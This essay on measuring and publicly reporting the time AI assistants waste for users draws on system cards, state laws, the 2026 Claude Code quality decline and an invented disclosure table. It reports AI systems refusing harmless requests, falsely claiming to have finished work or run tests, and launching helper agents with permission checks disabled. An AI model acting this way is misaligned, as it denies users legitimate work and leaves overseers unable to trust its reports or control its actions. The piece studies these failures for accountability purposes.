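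Adding lost time to the American incident definitions wouldn't help users choose a product, because California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries once a year.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must describe an incident's timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A company could use the same headings for a public account of a product failure that wasted its users' time.

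### The nearest measures in system cards

A *system card* is a developer's description of a model's abilities, tests and risks. SB 53 lets developers include their legally required transparency report in one. The report must list the languages a model supports, but it doesn't have to cover how well the model works in each. The law encourages fuller disclosure without requiring it, so companies could choose to report users' wasted time.

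Some cards cover needless refusals, which are a kind of failed attempt. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the models very rarely refused harmless requests in tests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals, based on challenging prompts from real use and from people trying to break the model. Because these prompts were chosen for their difficulty, they are good for comparing the two models but can't show how often an ordinary user gets refused.

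When Fable 5 detects a possibly dangerous topic, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5% of users' sessions on average, and that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. The switch doesn't always waste time, since the weaker model may still answer well.

However, an average of 5% could mean that every user triggers the safeguard in one session out of 20, or that one user in 20 triggers it in every session. Mike Famulare, a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that it triggered on the first turn of "essentially every session", including one where the only message was "hello" (*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*).

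How often a model falsely claims to have finished work is the most relevant measure, because users can lose hours to such claims. According to Anthropic's September 2026 card, Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to make them. Estimating the time lost would require the actual rate of false claims, the number of tasks and the average time lost to each false claim.

The same card gives a rate for some other misbehaviour, such as launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. This occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (individual model outputs) that Anthropic monitored during internal use. Stating the denominator is helpful because a long agent session can contain many completions. If each session had 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect up to 2% of sessions.

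Good test results also don't guarantee good performance elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Claude Code provided an example earlier that year.

### The decline of Claude Code

In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, posted a report on the code-sharing site GitHub about Anthropic's coding agent. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes Laurenzo as writing that Claude had "regressed to the point it cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering".

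The report covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls over several months of similar, complex work, according to Claw Times, which drew on reporting by The Register. A script detected when the agent stopped too soon, avoided responsibility for a problem or asked for permission to continue. It detected no cases before 8 March, then an average of ten a day until the end of the month. The agent also went from reading code 6.6 times before an edit to reading it twice, and it increasingly rewrote whole files instead of making small changes.

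None of these figures measures time. An agent that reads less may be working efficiently on an easy task, and a request for permission may prevent a mistake. Comparing similar work before and after the decline strengthens the evidence for a change, but only for that team. According to the report, as quoted in the forum thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report from its own session logs, so a model whose work was in question also did the analysis.

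Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, disputed the report's estimate that the model's thinking had become about 67% shallower by late February. Cherny said Anthropic had started hiding the thinking from users, so saved transcripts would contain less of it even if the model thought as much as before. This is a good objection to the estimate, but it doesn't explain why the agent read less code or stopped early. Cherny also confirmed that Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and said the program had notified users.

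On 23 April, Anthropic published a fuller explanation, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which blamed three changes.

| Change | Dates | Purpose | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorten long waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Cleared old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Make it quicker and cheaper to resume | A bug kept clearing it on every turn, so the agent forgot why it had done things |
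| Told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls | 16 to 20 April | Make it less wordy | Coding quality fell |

The first two changes were meant to reduce waiting. A company that measured only waiting time could have counted the first as an improvement, even if users then lost more time correcting the agent's work.

The list of causes may be incomplete. In a separate reply, Cherny examined five transcripts from someone who had used high effort throughout, so the lower default couldn't have caused the errors. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model decide how long to think, because the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. Anthropic was still investigating this, and its April account doesn't list the feature as a cause.

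Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. Its tests and staff use of the product didn't initially reproduce the problems. Many staff used different versions from the public, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) points out that the explanation came seven weeks after the decline began, and that users had meanwhile assumed they were causing the problem. One developer who replied to Cherny lost "perhaps a day of work" because they hadn't noticed the new default.

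Outsiders had no common measure of how much Claude Code had declined. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another company, Veracode, found that the new Opus 4.7 introduced security flaws in 52% of tasks, hardly more than the 51% for the older Opus 4.1. One of Anthropic's own broader tests showed a 3% drop due to the word limit. These tests measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other, but none measured how much time developers lost because of the decline.

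### What regular figures would have shown

If Anthropic had published the weekly share of Claude Code sessions with unproductive friction, users might have seen it rise by mid-March, more than five weeks before the full explanation. Most users kept the medium setting after 4 March, so a rise could have been visible if that setting caused much trouble. Users would at least have known that others were having the same trouble.

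The bug in idle sessions would have been harder to see. In an invented example, 20% of sessions normally contain unproductive friction, and a bug doubles that rate to 40% in idle sessions, which make up one in 20 of the total. The overall rate rises only to 21%. A random sample of 1,000 sessions has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so it would probably miss the rise. A sample of 1,000 idle sessions would make the problem obvious. A random sample of 100,000 sessions could also detect the rise, but wouldn't show that it came from idle sessions.

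The word limit lasted only four days, so even a weekly figure might have diluted its effect, and a monthly one almost certainly would have. Weekly rates also change when people bring harder tasks or when a different group of users arrives, so the figures could have given a reason to investigate but wouldn't have identified the cause.

Anthropic could have tracked such a rate internally without publishing it. It has since promised broader tests, more gradual releases and wider staff use of the public version, which should catch some future problems. Publishing the rate would also let customers see a decline before the company had settled on an explanation.

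### Whether it belongs in a safety report

Wasted time is probably the most common problem that assistants cause their users. In the study of coding agents by Tang and colleagues, only 0.07% of breakdowns caused damage that was hard to reverse. A safety report that covers only rare disasters therefore leaves out most of what goes wrong for users. They also can't use it to compare two assistants that are equally unlikely to help build a weapon but differ greatly in how often they waste users' time.

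The main objection to including wasted time is that minor failures would distract from severe risks. The European Commission defends its focus on serious incidents by arguing that authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action from them. If an assistant had ten million sessions a day and 1% of them wasted at least 15 minutes, reporting each case would require its developer to file 100,000 reports a day. That volume rules out treating each case as an incident, but the objection is much weaker against publishing one page of totals.

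Companies might also choose definitions that make their products look better. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave each test score as "the maximum at any effort", according to Fortune (2026), although a user may not choose the effort setting that produced it. Two Stanford University researchers told the magazine that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Measures of wasted time would be even easier to manipulate. The figures from the two studies of coding agents, about 5 and 41 per 100 messages, differ mainly because the studies counted different things, so a company could make its product look about eight times better just by choosing what to count.

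Fixed definitions and outside checks can reduce this problem, but an honest company that publishes a friction rate of 13% may still look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. An industry standard or a legal requirement would be fairer than voluntary reporting.

System cards are also an impractical place for most of these figures, because companies publish cards when they release models, and the Claude Code decline came from changes to the product around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model weights were unaffected. SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, so a friction rate in the previous card would have gone out of date. A monthly product quality report would work better.

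Such a report also fits better under consumer protection law. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's safety framework, but not about how much time its product wastes. Consumer law generally covers misleading claims about products, and the RAISE Act leaves companies' duties under other laws in place. California's new 15-minute rule for customer service chatbots already limits lost time without classifying it as a safety incident.

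The rate of false completion reports should appear in both the quality report and the system card. If an agent reports that it has run tests when it hasn't, the developer may lose hours looking for a bug in the wrong place. People also rely on agents' accounts of their own work when they decide how much to supervise them, and an agent that misreports small jobs may be unsafe to trust with large ones.

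### A disclosure a company could publish

The following invented example is for a chat and coding assistant with 40 million consumer sessions in a month.

| Item | Published entry |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Unproductive friction leads to confusion, delay or failure and brings no clarification, refinement or learning. Gross wasted time is the user's time on attempts that contributed nothing to the result. |
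| Denominator | All 40 million sessions, including those that ended in an error or after one message. Business accounts are excluded. |
| Detector result | A model-based classifier flagged 12% of 200,000 randomly chosen sessions. |
| Detector error | Reviewers found that 25% of flagged sessions had no unproductive friction and 5% of unflagged sessions did. They checked 1,000 of each. |
| Unproductive friction rate | 13.4% of sessions (12.2% to 14.6%) |
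| Estimated gross wasted time | 80 minutes per 100 sessions (55 to 117) |
| Users who lost more than an hour in the month | 3% of a panel of 2,000 volunteers (2.3% to 3.7%) |
| Friction rate by language | English 12%, other languages 15.5% |
| Friction rate by task | Writing 8%, coding 20%, everything else 17% |
| False completion reports | 8 per 1,000 tasks that the agent said it had finished (6 to 10), from 10,000 checked results |
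| Outside audit | The auditor's name, what they could examine, and any disagreements with the company |

The friction rate is higher than the share of flagged sessions because the detector misses more cases than it wrongly flags. Three-quarters of the flags are correct, so 9% of all sessions were correctly flagged, out of the 12% flagged. The detector also missed friction in 5% of the remaining 88%, which adds 4.4% and brings the total to 13.4%. If the company published only the detector result, it could lower its figure by using a detector that misses more cases.

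To estimate the minutes, the company times wasted attempts in volunteers' screen recordings. Suppose these show an average loss of 6 minutes per affected session, with a range from 4.5 to 8. Multiplying 6 minutes by 13.4 affected sessions per 100 gives about 80 minutes lost per 100 sessions. Across all 40 million sessions, users lost about 540,000 hours, with a range from 370,000 to 780,000 found by multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures. This estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to reveal a month in which the waste tripled.

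The company should state that this figure isn't a net loss of time, since the same users may have saved far more time than they wasted. It should also say whether it includes time spent on repairs after the session, which screen recordings will miss if they stop when the chat ends.

The breakdowns by language and task need their own error checks. A detector that works well in English may miss complaints in Polish, which would make the assistant look better for Polish speakers than it is. With 2,000 reviewed sessions in total, these rates would be accurate to within two or three percentage points at best. Less common languages would need extra reviews, and the company should mark a group as "too few to measure" instead of leaving it out.

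The auditor should receive the definitions before the month begins, confirm that the company sampled from every eligible session, and relabel some conversations independently. Reading the conversations requires users' consent, so the sample would be less representative. An arrangement like Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers would allow a random sample, but the auditor couldn't check the labels. The auditor could use both methods and report any large difference between the results.

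When the company changes its classifier, it should run the old and new versions on the same month's sessions and publish both rates. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't tell whether a fall from 13% to 10% came from a better assistant or from a classifier that misses more cases.
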